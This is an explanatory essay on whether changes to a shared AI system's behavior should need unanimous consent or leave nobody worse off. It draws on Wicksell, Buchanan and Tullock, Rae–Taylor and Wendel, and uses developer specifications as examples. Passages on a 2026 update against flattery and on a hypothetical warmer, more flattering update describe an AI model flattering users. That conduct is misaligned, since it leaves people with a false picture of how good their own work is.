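# Unanimity and Pareto-improvement requirements for changing a shared AI system's behavior

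## What the requirement says and how a shared AI system changes

A shared AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is one model or one set of behavior rules that serves many people. If the developer makes the model more cautious about medical questions, a nurse and a worried parent both get the more cautious model, whether or not they wanted it. People want different things, so most changes please some of them and annoy others. One way to protect the people who would lose out is to forbid any change that leaves somebody worse off or that somebody refuses to accept.

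The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed something close to this requirement for tax votes in 1896, and James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made it the starting point of a theory of constitutions in 1962. Applying it to AI requires a few terms from economics and voting theory, and some knowledge of how developers change their models and who gets a say in those changes.

### The terms

Three flatmates share one thermostat, which stands at 19 degrees. Ana would like 18, Ben is happy with 19, and Carla would like 21.

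A *Pareto improvement*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Suppose the radiator knocks at night, keeping Ana and Ben awake but not Carla. A free repair is a Pareto improvement because Ana and Ben gain and Carla loses nothing. Let u_i(x) be how well off person i is in situation x. A move from x to y is a Pareto improvement if u_i(y) ≥ u_i(x) for every person i, and u_i(y) > u_i(x) for at least one.

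A situation is *Pareto-efficient* if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. With the radiator quiet, 19 degrees is efficient because anything warmer is worse for Ana and Ben, and anything cooler is worse for Ben and Carla. An efficient situation can still be unfair. If two people split a cake and a third gets none, the split is efficient, because the third can get cake only if one of the others gives some up.

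A *unanimity rule* is a voting rule that passes a change only if every member accepts it. The flat has one if nobody may turn the dial until all three flatmates agree. Each flatmate then has a *veto*, the power to block a change alone, so Ana can keep the flat from going up to 20. The *default*, which economists call the "status quo", is whatever stays in force if the members don't agree on a change. Here it is 19 degrees.

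The Pareto comparison alone does not rank 19 degrees against 20, because moving the dial either way makes someone worse off. Requiring every change to be a Pareto improvement is stronger, because it also rules out changes between settings that the comparison cannot rank.

### A test and a procedure

The requirement can be applied as a test or as a procedure, and people often confuse the two. In the test, someone, perhaps the developer or an outside auditor, estimates how each person or group fares before and after the change, and blocks the change if the estimate falls for any of them. The tester doesn't need anyone's permission. In the procedure, the developer asks everyone to accept the change and goes ahead if nobody refuses, without anyone having to measure its effects.

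The unanimity and Pareto requirements would give nearly the same answers if people knew exactly how a change would affect them, voted only on that, and agreed with whoever applies the Pareto test about what counts as being worse off, which is itself hard to define. The answers could still differ because someone unaffected by the change could vote either way. In practice, they differ more.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI changed its GPT-6 model to give shorter answers with less flattery. According to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, Releasebot's running copy of the company's announcements, the change reached users on the Free and Go plans and those who had not signed in, while the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. Even if plainer answers do these users good, someone who enjoys the praise might have vetoed the update if each user had a veto. Others might have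 vetoed it because they misread the announcement or hoped to trade their consent for something else.

The reverse update, which would make answers warmer and more flattering, could win every vote and still leave people with a worse idea of how good their own work is. It would then meet the unanimity requirement but fail a Pareto-improvement test that measured how accurately people judge their work.

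OpenAI's guidance for its models, quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, addresses a small-scale version of this problem. According to OpenAI, a model that aims at immediate approval fails people in the cases they did not foresee, and a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. OpenAI says the model should raise the overlooked consequences and help the user think, without treating its guess about the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. The passage is about a model and the person instructing it, but both dangers also apply to changes that affect everyone, since a vote can reward whatever people like at first sight and a test requires someone to decide what is good for other people.

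The choice between the procedure and the test also determines who holds power. The procedure gives each user some, whereas a developer that runs the test itself keeps all of its power and only promises to restrain it. That promise is little protection for a minority that already distrusts the developer.

### How developers set and change behavior

A developer can alter a shared system at several points. The most visible is the *behavior specification*, a document that sets out how the developer's model should behave. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, since 2024. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026), published in the legal-policy outlet Lawfare, compares the Model Spec to case law, with sample prompts and examples of good and bad answers under each principle.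 Claude's constitution is more philosophical and explains at length what honesty is and why it matters. By McMullan and Frazier's count, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two labs that publish a stand-alone document of this kind.

How much of a system is shared depends partly on its specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from starting points, which they can. (OpenAI calls these starting points "defaults", a different sense of the word from the one above.) For example, a hard rule prohibits helping a user make a bomb, but the model will generally mock a user who asks it to, although it would not normally be abusive. Someone who dislikes a new tone can ask for the old one back with a little effort, so a change in tone does less damage than a change in a hard rule. But people who never adjust anything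 still get whatever starting point the developer picked.

A document changes a model's behavior only through training. One common method is training on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model toward the kind they prefer, so the raters' tastes affect the answers every user gets. Anthropic also uses a method called Constitutional AI. According to Fortune (2026), the model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles during training, so the developer does not depend on human feedback alone. McMullan and Frazier add that developers can use a specification to guide the writing of artificial training examples, or to score the model afterwards.

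Many choices come earlier still. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) go through the development process step by step, starting with whether to build a system for a given use at all, then which data to collect, how to label it, what kind of model to build and what to train it for. At each step they find people with a legitimate interest in the outcome. A requirement that covered only the published specification would miss most of these choices.

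A quick way to change a shared AI system's behavior is to rewrite its *system prompt* (or system message), the instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's conversation. This needs no retraining and takes effect at once, often without users noticing. OpenAI has publicly promised that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

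A developer can also replace a model, withdrawing it and moving everyone to the next one. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ChatGPT users on July 9, 2026, and announced in November that it was aiming to retire the model from ordinary chat on December 23, less than six months after the rollout began. According to Releasebot, it had already withdrawn GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on October 14, though outside developers kept their access. A new model differs from the old one in many ways at once, and a user asked to accept or refuse it has to give a single answer to all the changes.

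The model's behavior also differs from the written rules. OpenAI usually writes its Spec for a point between the present and three months ahead. It says its models do not yet fully match the text because training lags behind, sometimes teaches the wrong thing, cannot cover every case, and can produce right answers for reasons that fail in new situations. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* includes a similar warning. This widens the gap between the Pareto test and the unanimity procedure. People voting on a specification's wording are voting on intended behavior, while a tester can run the trained model and see how it actually behaves. Everyone could approve a text in good faith, and some of them could still be worse off once the trained model is in use.

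### Who decides today

At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version. Dozens of staff have written parts of it. The company also takes in feedback forms, public criticism and what it calls democratic inputs, and says it has made many changes in response. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how OpenAI sees each party's role. The company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models. Outside developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

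Anthropic names contributors to its constitution, including people outside the company and several Claude models. It treats the document as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, so any other training or instruction has to be consistent with it. Anthropic publishes the constitution partly so that readers can tell intended behavior from unintended behavior and send useful feedback. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline models but not some specialized ones.

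All of this is consultation, and neither company gives its users a veto. McMullan and Frazier point out that neither document has a democratic process behind it, and that no independent body settles disputes over what the text means. Bachmann and colleagues say that across the industry, a small number of people make many of the consequential choices centrally.

OpenAI was pleasantly surprised to find that "real consensus is often possible" once the drafters write down the tradeoffs precisely. This gives some support to a unanimity requirement, but it describes people who work on the same document inside one company. It is weak evidence about millions of users who have never met and who want different things. The October 2026 revision met with disagreement outside the company. Mowshowitz, who could comment on his blog but had no vote, thought most of the line edits were improvements. He also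 thought it a mistake to cut back the passages on loving humanity and being curious, which OpenAI had classed as style guidance.

### Three groups and one setting

In a made-up example, three groups of equal size, A, B and C, share an assistant whose caution can be set from 0 to 10. At 0 it answers every request, and at 10 it refuses any request with the slightest risk. Group A wants 2, group B wants 5 and group C wants 8. Each group loses one unit of well-being for every step between the actual setting and its ideal. The default is 6, and someone proposes lowering it to 5.

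| Group | Ideal setting | Loss at 6 | Loss at 5 | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | gains 1 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0 | gains 1 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 3 | loses 1 |

The move helps A and B and hurts C. It passes a majority vote by two groups to one, but it fails both versions of the Pareto requirement, because a tester would see C's loss and C would refuse consent. The two versions agree here only because the example assumes that each group knows its own interest and votes on it. The example also assumes that everyone in a group wants the same thing and that the groups cannot each have their own setting.

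The case for the requirement is easiest to see from C's position. Under majority rule, C has no way to block a change that hurts it if A and B both want that change. Adding up the gains and losses gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, a net gain, but only if a unit means the same to every group. It might not if, for example, A consists of professionals who find refusals a nuisance and C consists of parents who fear that a reckless answer will get a child hurt. If one of C's units weighs as much as w of the others', the total is 2 − w, which is negative when w is greater than 2.

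There is no agreed way to find w. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of well-being, and many have preferred to avoid it. The Pareto requirement avoids it by blocking the move for every positive value of w. C doesn't have to persuade A and B that its loss is large or outweighs their gains, because any loss is enough. C could block the move even if w were a hundredth, and the change meant a great deal to A and B and almost nothing to C.

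## Unanimity from Wicksell's tax votes to Buchanan and Tullock

Parliaments usually decide what the state will buy in one vote and who will pay for it in another. Wicksell thought this was a mistake, because a majority can vote for a bridge it wants and make people who will never cross it pay much of the cost. In 1896 he proposed that parliament should vote on each new project together with a plan for sharing its cost, and that the package should pass only if everyone, or nearly everyone, accepted it.

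In *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (Wicksell, 1958), the English translation of his essay, Wicksell describes his proposal as a method for securing as much justice as people can attain in practice, not as a new idea of justice. It rests on the old and simple idea that nobody should pay more for a public service than it is worth to them. Markets already work this way because buyers can refuse a price they find too high, but taxpayers can't refuse a tax. As Thomas explains in *Knut Wicksell* (2023), Wicksell wanted decisions about public spending to be as voluntary as a purchase.

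### Voting on the project and the bill together

Suppose three people could build a bridge that costs 75. It is worth 60 to the first person, 30 to the second and 10 to the third, or 100 in total.

| Person | Worth of the bridge | Equal share | Result | Share in proportion to worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 25 | gains 35 | 45 | gains 15 |
| Second | 30 | 25 | gains 5 | 22.5 | gains 7.5 |
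| Third | 10 | 25 | loses 15 | 7.5 | gains 2.5 |

If they share the cost equally, the bridge passes a majority vote by two to one and the third person loses 15. Under Wicksell's rule the third person refuses, and whoever wants the bridge has to propose a split that all three will accept. They could charge each person three-quarters of what the bridge is worth to him or her. Shares of 55, 15 and 5 would also leave all three better off, so the rule doesn't settle how they divide the gain.

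A split that everyone can accept exists whenever the bridge is worth more in total than it costs. Let b_i be its worth to person i, B the sum of these, and C the cost. If each person pays b_i × C/B, the payments add up to C, and each payment is below b_i if B is greater than C. If B is smaller than C, somebody must pay more than the bridge is worth to them, however the cost is split. Wicksell concluded that if members of parliament look for an acceptable split and can't find one, this proves the project isn't worth its cost. He thought no other proof was possible, because only the people themselves know what the project is worth to them.

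Majority voting with fixed tax shares can approve a project that costs more than it is worth and reject one that is worth more than it costs. If the bridge is worth 30, 30 and nothing to the three people, equal shares of 25 give two of them a gain of 5 each, and they outvote the third, although the three together lose 15. If it is worth 65, 10 and 10, equal shares make two people lose, and they vote down a bridge worth 85. Wicksell's rule blocks the first bridge and allows the second, for example with shares of 61, 7 and 7. Wicksell therefore expected the state to do more under his rule. He thought much of the opposition to useful public projects would disappear once people knew they would never have to pay more than they or their representatives had accepted. Thomas notes that some of Wicksell's best-known followers, including Buchanan, did not share this expectation.

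The argument assumes that a project costs people nothing beyond their tax shares. Shibata (2005), in *Separating and Combining Fiscal Functions*, gives the example of ferry crews, who usually oppose a bridge across their channel, even if they would use it and pay little for it, because it puts them out of work. Suppose the third person works on the ferry and would lose 12 in wages. The bridge is now worth 10 − 12 = −2 to that person before any tax, so even a tax share of zero is unacceptable. The project is still worthwhile overall, with 88 in net benefits against a cost of 75, but unanimous consent now requires paying the third person. If the first person pays 52, the second pays 26 and the third receives 3, they gain 8, 4 and 1. Shibata adds that the payment and the bridge have to be in the same package. If the third person receives the 3 unconditionally beforehand, they have no reason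 to vote for the bridge afterwards.

A change to a shared AI system is often more like the ferry case than the simple bridge. When the three groups in the earlier example consider making their assistant less cautious, group C loses because of the change itself, and there is no tax share to reduce. Giving C a veto would therefore copy only half of Wicksell's proposal. The other half let people revise a bad package until it was acceptable, which requires something to adjust, such as a payment to C or a second change that C wants.

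US states with supermajority rules for raising taxes also don't require legislators to vote on a tax and the spending it funds as one package. Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, counts 16 states with these supermajority rules, with a threshold of two-thirds in California and three-quarters in Arkansas. Because the threshold applies only to the tax, a rejected tax is weak evidence of whether the spending was worthwhile.

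### Why Wicksell settled for near-unanimity

Wicksell would have given the veto to elected representatives rather than to each citizen. According to Wagner, in *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*, he assumed that proportional representation would produce a parliament resembling the population in miniature, so that agreement among its members would come close to agreement among the people. This matters for AI because a developer could hardly negotiate with millions of users individually but might negotiate with a panel of them.

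Even in a parliament, one stubborn member could stop a project that all the others wanted, or demand a reward for letting it through. Thomas lists obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of political injustice that concerned Wicksell, along with the tyranny of accidental majorities. Wicksell therefore relaxed the rule to "approximate unanimity". Wagner gives three-quarters and seven-eighths as examples. Filoso's list also includes five-eighths, which is much closer to a simple majority than to unanimity.

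Wagner describes the choice of voting rule as a tradeoff between two errors. A group can go ahead with a project that is not worth its cost to everyone who pays, or it can fail to carry out one that is. Full unanimity prevents the first error but makes the second more common, because good projects fail in complicated bargaining. Each step down from unanimity makes the second error less common and the first more common.

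The same people may bear the first error every time. Under a seven-eighths rule, a parliament of 200 can overrule 25 members. If those 25 represent a single minority, that minority has no more power to stop an unwanted tax than it would have under majority rule. It is still safer, because the other 175 must all agree before they can impose anything on it.

### A fair starting point

A veto protects what people have now, including things they should perhaps not have. Wicksell acknowledged this when he wrote, in the translation that Shibata quotes, that "justice in taxation tacitly presupposes justice in the existing distribution of property and income". In the bridge example, the third person may value the bridge at only 10 because he or she is poor. The first person may be willing to pay 60 because of an inherited fortune, and a split that both accept does nothing about that fortune.

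Wicksell wanted to correct the starting point first. Thomas reports that he proposed confiscatory inheritance taxes, and Filoso adds reforms aimed at income from owning land. But a large inheritance tax leaves the heirs worse off, so they would veto it under the voting rule it is supposed to make fair. Filoso concludes that Wicksell never found a way around this.

Wicksell's two most influential readers each gave up part of his scheme. The economist Richard Musgrave divided the government's budget into separate branches. As Shibata describes the plan, the branch that redistributes income would decide by majority or qualified majority, because one person's gain there is another's loss. The branch that buys public services would then aim at unanimity, starting from the corrected distribution. Musgrave thus kept Wicksell's fair starting point but used compulsion to reach it. Buchanan gave up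 the fair starting point to preserve consent, arguing that any agreement has to begin from where people stand now. He also moved the demand for unanimity from particular taxes to the rules for making decisions.

*The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2006), a history of the dispute, notes that both men thought Wicksell's work original and agreed that the rules for making social decisions matter, but interpreted his work in radically different ways. In *Wicksell's Unanimity Rule*, Johnson (2005) counted who cited Wicksell and how often, and found that Buchanan's reading had come to dominate the field, though that doesn't make it the better reading.

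The same disagreement arises for AI. Nobody asked users to accept how today's assistants behave, so a veto over changes would protect settings that the developers chose. A follower of Musgrave would want a fair process to correct those settings first, even against some people's wishes, and introduce vetoes afterwards. A follower of Buchanan would start from the present settings and ask what procedure for changing them everyone could accept. Winer, Tridimas and Hettich (2008), in *Social Welfare and Coercion in Public Finance*, point out that Buchanan's approach leaves out existing coercion. Coercion, in their measure, is how much better off a person would be if free to choose the amount of a public service at the tax price that person actually faces. A strict Pareto requirement limits how much new coercion a change can bring, but does nothing about the coercion that already exists.

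### The two costs of a voting rule

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) turned Wicksell's compromise into a general method for choosing a voting rule. They imagine one person deciding how many members of a group must agree before the group can act. This person wants to minimize his or her own expected costs, which are of two kinds.

*External cost* is the loss a person expects from decisions others make against his or her wishes. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock begin with the rule under which this cost is highest, where any single member can act for everyone. They picture a town that pays for road repairs out of taxes and lets any resident order one. If the town has 1,000 equal taxpayers, a repair costing 10,000 costs the resident who orders it only 10, so people order far too many repairs. If two residents have to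 agree, fewer wasteful repairs go through. The external cost keeps falling as the rule requires more people to agree, and it reaches zero when everyone must agree, since nobody will knowingly accept a decision that leaves them worse off.

Buchanan and Tullock point out that an outvoted taxpayer is in the same position as someone whose laundry is dirtied by a neighboring factory's smoke, since neither can stop the harm or claim compensation for it. Economists had written a good deal about harm from factory smoke, but very little about harm from collective decisions.

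*Decision cost* is the time, effort and bargaining needed to reach the required agreement. If a rule requires 60 out of 100 people to agree and one of the 60 makes unreasonable demands, the others can turn to somebody else. Under unanimity they can't replace anyone, so each member can hold out for a better deal. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected decision costs to rise steeply near unanimity. In a large group, these costs might approach infinity, counting the value of the good bargains that people fail to strike.

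The number of people who must agree matters less than whether others can take the place of those who refuse. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock compare a small group that must be unanimous with a larger group in which a majority of the same size can act. If the groups have 51 and 100 members, both need 51 people to consent, but the larger group can get them more easily because it has 49 others to ask. They also mention American towns where 20 percent of the nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting consent from 80 percent of the owners is far easier than getting it from all of them. An AI developer that wants broad agreement without much difficulty might therefore do better with a large user panel and a high threshold than with a small panel in which each member has a veto.

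The best rule for the person choosing is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs. Let q be the share of the group that must agree. In a made-up example, the external cost is 100(1−q)² and the decision cost is 50q². The total is

T(q) = 100(1−q)² + 50q².

Its slope is −200(1−q) + 100q, which is zero when q = 2/3. The table's last column shows the total when external costs are ten times larger.

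| Share who must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total with external costs ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| Two-thirds | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 32 | 36 | 72 |
| 90% | 1 | 40.5 | 41.5 | 50.5 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 47.6 |
| Everyone | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With the original numbers, a two-thirds rule has the lowest total cost, 33.3, compared with 50 for unanimity. The best share rises to about 0.95 if external costs are ten times larger, or if decision costs are ten times smaller, as they might be if AI agents bargained on people's behalf. For curves of this shape, with a in place of 100 and b in place of 50, the best share is a/(a+b), so it depends only on the ratio of a to b.

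When external costs are large, unanimity is almost as good as the best rule, with a total cost of 50 compared with 47.6, while a simple majority is far worse at 262.5. This gives someone who is unsure how large the external costs are some reason to err on the side of a high threshold.

These results depend on the shape of the curves, which nobody has measured for any AI system. The external cost curve in the example flattens out as it approaches unanimity, so winning over the last few people brings almost no extra protection, and the best rule always requires less than unanimity. If the external cost is instead a straight line, 100(1−q), and the decision cost is 50q², the total falls all the way to q = 1, so unanimity is the best rule. If both costs are straight lines and equally steep, 100(1−q) and 100q, the total is 100 whatever the rule. Two very different rules can also tie for best.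 With an external cost of 100(1−q²) and a decision cost of 100q, the total is 100 at q = 0 and q = 1 but 125 at q = 1/2, so the person would accept either extreme but not a majority vote.

Sometimes it is best to make no collective decision. Suppose that leaving everyone to do as they like costs the person 40. In the original example, T(q) is below 40 only when q is between about 46 and 88 percent. Under unanimity it is 50, so the person would rather leave the matter to individuals. The defaults that OpenAI lets users override already work this way. If users can each pick a tone with little harm to others, they don't need to vote on it.

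Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property or basic rights, and to accept a lower threshold for ordinary public services. A behavior specification could follow the same pattern, with a higher threshold for changing how the model treats private information than for changing how long its answers are. The threshold can also be lower if people can leave. Buchanan and Tullock assumed for simplicity that members have to stay in the group, but an unhappy user can often switch to another assistant. If the option to switch halves the external costs in the example, the best threshold falls from two-thirds to one-half.

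They also denied that one half is special, treating 51 percent as just another point on the curve, hardly better than 49. This was probably too quick, because with a threshold below one half, two separate groups can pass opposite decisions. If 40 percent of users could change an assistant's tone, one group of that size could make it chattier on Monday and a different group could undo the change on Tuesday. A simple majority rule prevents this unless someone changes sides. That gives it a practical advantage over any lower threshold, but not over two-thirds.

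### Agreeing on the rules before the decisions

A majority cannot simply vote itself the right to decide by majority, because that vote would need its own voting rule, which the group would also have to choose. Buchanan and Tullock stop this regress by assuming that everyone must agree on the constitution, meaning the rules for making later decisions. The group can then make those decisions by whatever rules its members have agreed on, including majority rule.

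Buchanan and Tullock thought people could agree on rules even where they would never agree on individual decisions. A person choosing a rule that will last for years doesn't know which proposals will come up or which side he or she will be on. Buchanan and Tullock compare this to players settling the rules of a game before it starts. No player knows which rule will help them in a particular round, so each wants rules that make a good game for an average player. A completely selfish person might therefore choose the same rules as a completely unselfish one.

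This also avoids the problem of comparing one person's well-being with another's. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock point out that people choosing a rule only have to compare their own gains from being on the winning side with their own losses from being on the losing side.

Everyone may sensibly agree to a two-thirds rule and then find that the group uses it to pass a change that hurts some of them. Buchanan and Tullock accept that even the most rational constitution will allow some decisions that are not Pareto improvements, because members expect easier bargaining to help them more than being outvoted will hurt them. People who agree to such a rule can reasonably expect to benefit from it over many decisions, but they lose the guarantee that unanimity provided on each one.

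For a shared AI system, the two levels are agreeing on how a behavior specification may be amended and agreeing on each amendment. Suppose that groups A, B and C know ten amendments are coming. Each amendment will help two groups by 1 and hurt the third by 1, but nobody knows which group will lose. If every group can veto any amendment, all ten fail and nobody gains. If two groups out of three can pass an amendment, all ten pass. Each group then expects to gain 1 from two-thirds of the amendments and lose 1 from the rest, an average gain of 1/3 per amendment and about 3.3 in total. All three groups therefore have a reason to accept the two-out-of-three rule unanimously, even though each amendment will hurt one of them.

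The result changes if each amendment hurts the losing group enough. If that group loses 3, every group expects to lose 1/3 per amendment, and all three would rather keep their vetoes. The groups break even when the loss is 2.

It changes even more if one group knows that it will always lose. If all ten amendments make the assistant less cautious, and C always wants more caution, C expects to lose 10 and will refuse the two-out-of-three rule. C might still accept that rule for tone, where it doesn't know which side it will be on, while insisting on a veto over caution. Everyone is therefore more likely to agree to an amendment procedure with different thresholds for different subjects than to one with a single threshold.

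Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged this limit, writing that their analysis has little relevance for a society sharply divided by class, race, religion or ethnicity if the divisions produce predictable coalitions and one coalition has a clear advantage from the start. A dominant group that acts only on its economic interest would not agree to share its power equally. They thought the limit less serious where people can move between groups, since coalitions then tend not to last.

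In AI, the developer is the hardest case for the theory. Buchanan and Tullock's argument depends on people being unsure what position they will be in when later decisions are made. A user choosing an amendment procedure may not know whether the next ten changes will help or hurt. The developer, however, will go on writing the specification and training the model, so it knows it will have a large say in all ten changes unless it gives away some of its power. The argument therefore gives it little self-interested reason to ask users to agree to an amendment procedure. It would need other reasons, such as pressure from governments or a wish to keep users' trust.

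Turnover among users is a smaller difficulty. People who sign up next year will not have agreed to a procedure that others accept today. They could accept it by joining, as new members of a club do, but their consent is weaker if every good assistant has similar terms.

### How often people get what they want

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae instead asked which voting rule would most often give a person the outcome he or she prefers. His answer was majority rule, and Michael Taylor proved it the same year.

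The Rae–Taylor theorem rests on strong assumptions. In its simple form, members vote sincerely for or against one proposed change at a time. They all have the same chance of favoring a change, and they form their opinions independently. Each considers the passage of a change they oppose exactly as bad as the failure of one they favor. There are no decision costs, and nobody can pay for votes.

Suppose each member of a group of three is equally likely to favor or oppose a change. Under majority rule, a member loses only if both of the others disagree, which has a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the member gets the preferred outcome 75 percent of the time. Under unanimity, a member who opposes the change can always block it. A member who favors it succeeds only if both of the others favor it too, which again has a chance of 1/4. Overall, a member's chance of getting the preferred outcome under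 unanimity is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, or 62.5 percent.

However the members vote, following the majority satisfies at least as many people as doing the opposite. Majority rule therefore gives the highest average rate of satisfaction, and if the members all have the same chances, each member's own chance equals the average. This argument doesn't need the even odds, which make unanimity look better than it often is. If each member of a very large group has an 80 percent chance of favoring a change, majority rule will almost certainly pass it and satisfy about 80 percent of them, while unanimity will almost certainly block it and satisfy about 20 percent.

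Defenders of unanimity reply that the theorem counts an unwanted change and a blocked change as equally bad, although they often aren't. Someone who has built a working routine around an assistant may lose more from a change that disrupts that routine than they would gain from an improvement of the same size. In other cases, blocking a change is worse, for example when the change would stop the assistant from giving dangerous medical advice.

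To make the reply exact, suppose an unwanted change is k times as bad for a member as having a wanted change blocked. Under majority rule in the group of three, a member has a 1/8 chance of each error, so the expected loss is (1 + k)/8. Unanimity never imposes an unwanted change, but it has a 3/8 chance of blocking a wanted one. Its expected loss is therefore 3/8, which is lower than majority rule's when k is greater than 2.

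This reply is a good argument for a high threshold, but in a large group it hardly ever justifies giving each person a veto. If every supporter of a change loses 1 when it fails and every opponent loses k when it passes, the average loss is lowest when the change passes only if more than k/(1 + k) of the members support it. That threshold is one half when k is 1, two-thirds when k is 2, and nine-tenths when k is 9. Unanimity is best only if k is greater than the number of members minus one. With a million users, an unwanted change would have to hurt each opponent more than 999,999 times as much as a blocked change hurts each supporter.

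Buchanan and Tullock reached the opposite conclusion, that any rational person would support unanimity in a world without decision costs. The two results conflict because Buchanan and Tullock let the people who would gain from a change pay those who would lose. If bargaining is free, any change whose gains exceed its losses will then win everyone's consent, and a veto will block only changes that do more harm than good. In Rae and Taylor's setting, people can only vote yes or no, so a single veto can stop a change worth a great deal to everyone else. A vote on an assistant's tone or caution, with no payment attached, is closer to this setting.

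The theorem is least useful for a group that is always outvoted, because it assumes that everyone has the same chances. Suppose A and B always agree with each other, C always disagrees with them, and A and B favor half of the proposed changes. Under majority rule, A and B always get their way and C never does. Under unanimity, nothing passes, so all three get their way half the time, when they oppose a change. The average falls from 67 percent to 50 percent, but C rises from zero to 50, so C would choose unanimity even if it thought that blocking a change it wanted was exactly as bad as passing one it opposed.

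## Why almost no change leaves nobody worse off

A strict Pareto requirement blocks a change if it leaves even one person worse off, and a popular AI system has millions of users. Suppose an update has a 1 percent chance of hurting each person, independently of the others. If n people use the system, the chance that nobody is hurt is 0.99^n, which is about 90 percent for 10 people, 37 percent for 100 and 0.004 percent for 1,000. For a million users to have even a 37 percent chance that nobody is hurt, each person's risk would have to be one in a million.

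People who use an assistant for similar things tend to gain or lose together, so their risks are not independent. If 1,000 users form 10 groups of 100 that each gain or lose as a whole, and each group has a 1 percent chance of losing, the probability that nobody loses is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. This probability depends much more on the number of groups than on the number of people.

An update hurts ten people on average in both cases. With independent risks, almost every update hurts about ten scattered people. With groups, nine updates out of ten hurt nobody and so pass the test, but roughly one in ten hurts a minority of a hundred people who have something in common.

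Real groups are also less uniform than this. Sallee (2019), in *Pigou Creates Losers*, used gasoline tax data to test whether payments to households could make everyone better off. He found that they could not, and that plausible policies would probably leave a large fraction of households worse off. A government can base payments only on household characteristics it can observe, and these don't predict closely enough how much each household will lose from the tax. A developer that sorts users by occupation has the same problem. One nurse may use the assistant to check drug doses and another to write to her landlord, so an update can help nurses on average and still hurt many of them.

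### Directions that everyone likes

Developers don't pick updates at random, so they could look for one that leaves nobody worse off. Whether they can find one depends on how many things they can adjust.

Suppose an assistant has two settings, caution and answer length. A small change to them is a direction on a flat map, such as "slightly less cautious and slightly longer". Each group has a favorite direction. It gains from small changes within a quarter turn of that direction and loses from those beyond that, so it approves half of all directions. A change helps everyone if it lies in every group's approved half.

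With more settings the map has more dimensions, but each group still approves half of the directions. Let g_i be group i's favorite direction and v the proposed change. The group gains if the angle between g_i and v is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently, if their dot product g_i · v is positive. A Pareto improvement exists if a single v makes this product positive for every group.

In 1962 the mathematician J. G. Wendel worked out how likely this is when the favorite directions are random. With n groups and d dimensions, the chance that they share at least one direction is

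P(n, d) = 2^(−(n−1)) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n−1.

The case of three groups and two settings shows why. Each change to the settings is a direction on a flat map, and each group has a line through the starting point that separates the directions it approves from those it rejects. The three lines cut the map into six slices. Suppose the lines stay fixed and a coin toss decides which side of its line each group approves. The three tosses can land in eight equally likely ways, and in six of them, one for each slice, all three groups approve the same slice. The chance that some change has everyone's approval is therefore 6/8, or 75 percent.

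With n groups there are 2n slices and 2^n ways for the coins to land, so the probability is 2n/2^n, or n/2^(n−1). For ten groups that is 20/1,024, or about 2 percent. Morrison became interested in the problem when all eight balls in a game of bocce landed on one side of the target ball (*From bocce to positivity*, 2013). By the same formula, the chance of that was one in 16. In three or more dimensions, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents replace the lines, and dividing the number of regions they create by 2^n gives Wendel's formula.

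| Groups | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 6% | 31% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% | 9% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.004% | 0.04% | 1% | 50% |

More dimensions help because people who disagree about one may agree about another. If a developer can adjust only caution, and A wants less while C wants more, any change makes one of them worse off. If it can also adjust length, it may find that A and C both want shorter answers.

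Wendel's formula also gives the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. A shared direction is therefore certain when there are no more groups than dimensions, and has a chance of exactly one half when there are twice as many groups as dimensions. When the numbers are large, the chance drops abruptly from near certainty to near zero as the number of dimensions falls. With 100 groups, it is about 98 percent in 60 dimensions, 50 percent in 50 and 2 percent in 40.

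Even when some direction is good for every group, a developer has to find it. A small random change has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of suiting all ten groups, however many dimensions there are. Some training algorithms search for such a direction.

The number of dimensions, d, depends on how many things users care about. If they care only about caution, length and warmth, every change affects them through those three things, and d is 3. A large model can therefore have too few dimensions for the number of groups, even though it has billions of adjustable numbers.

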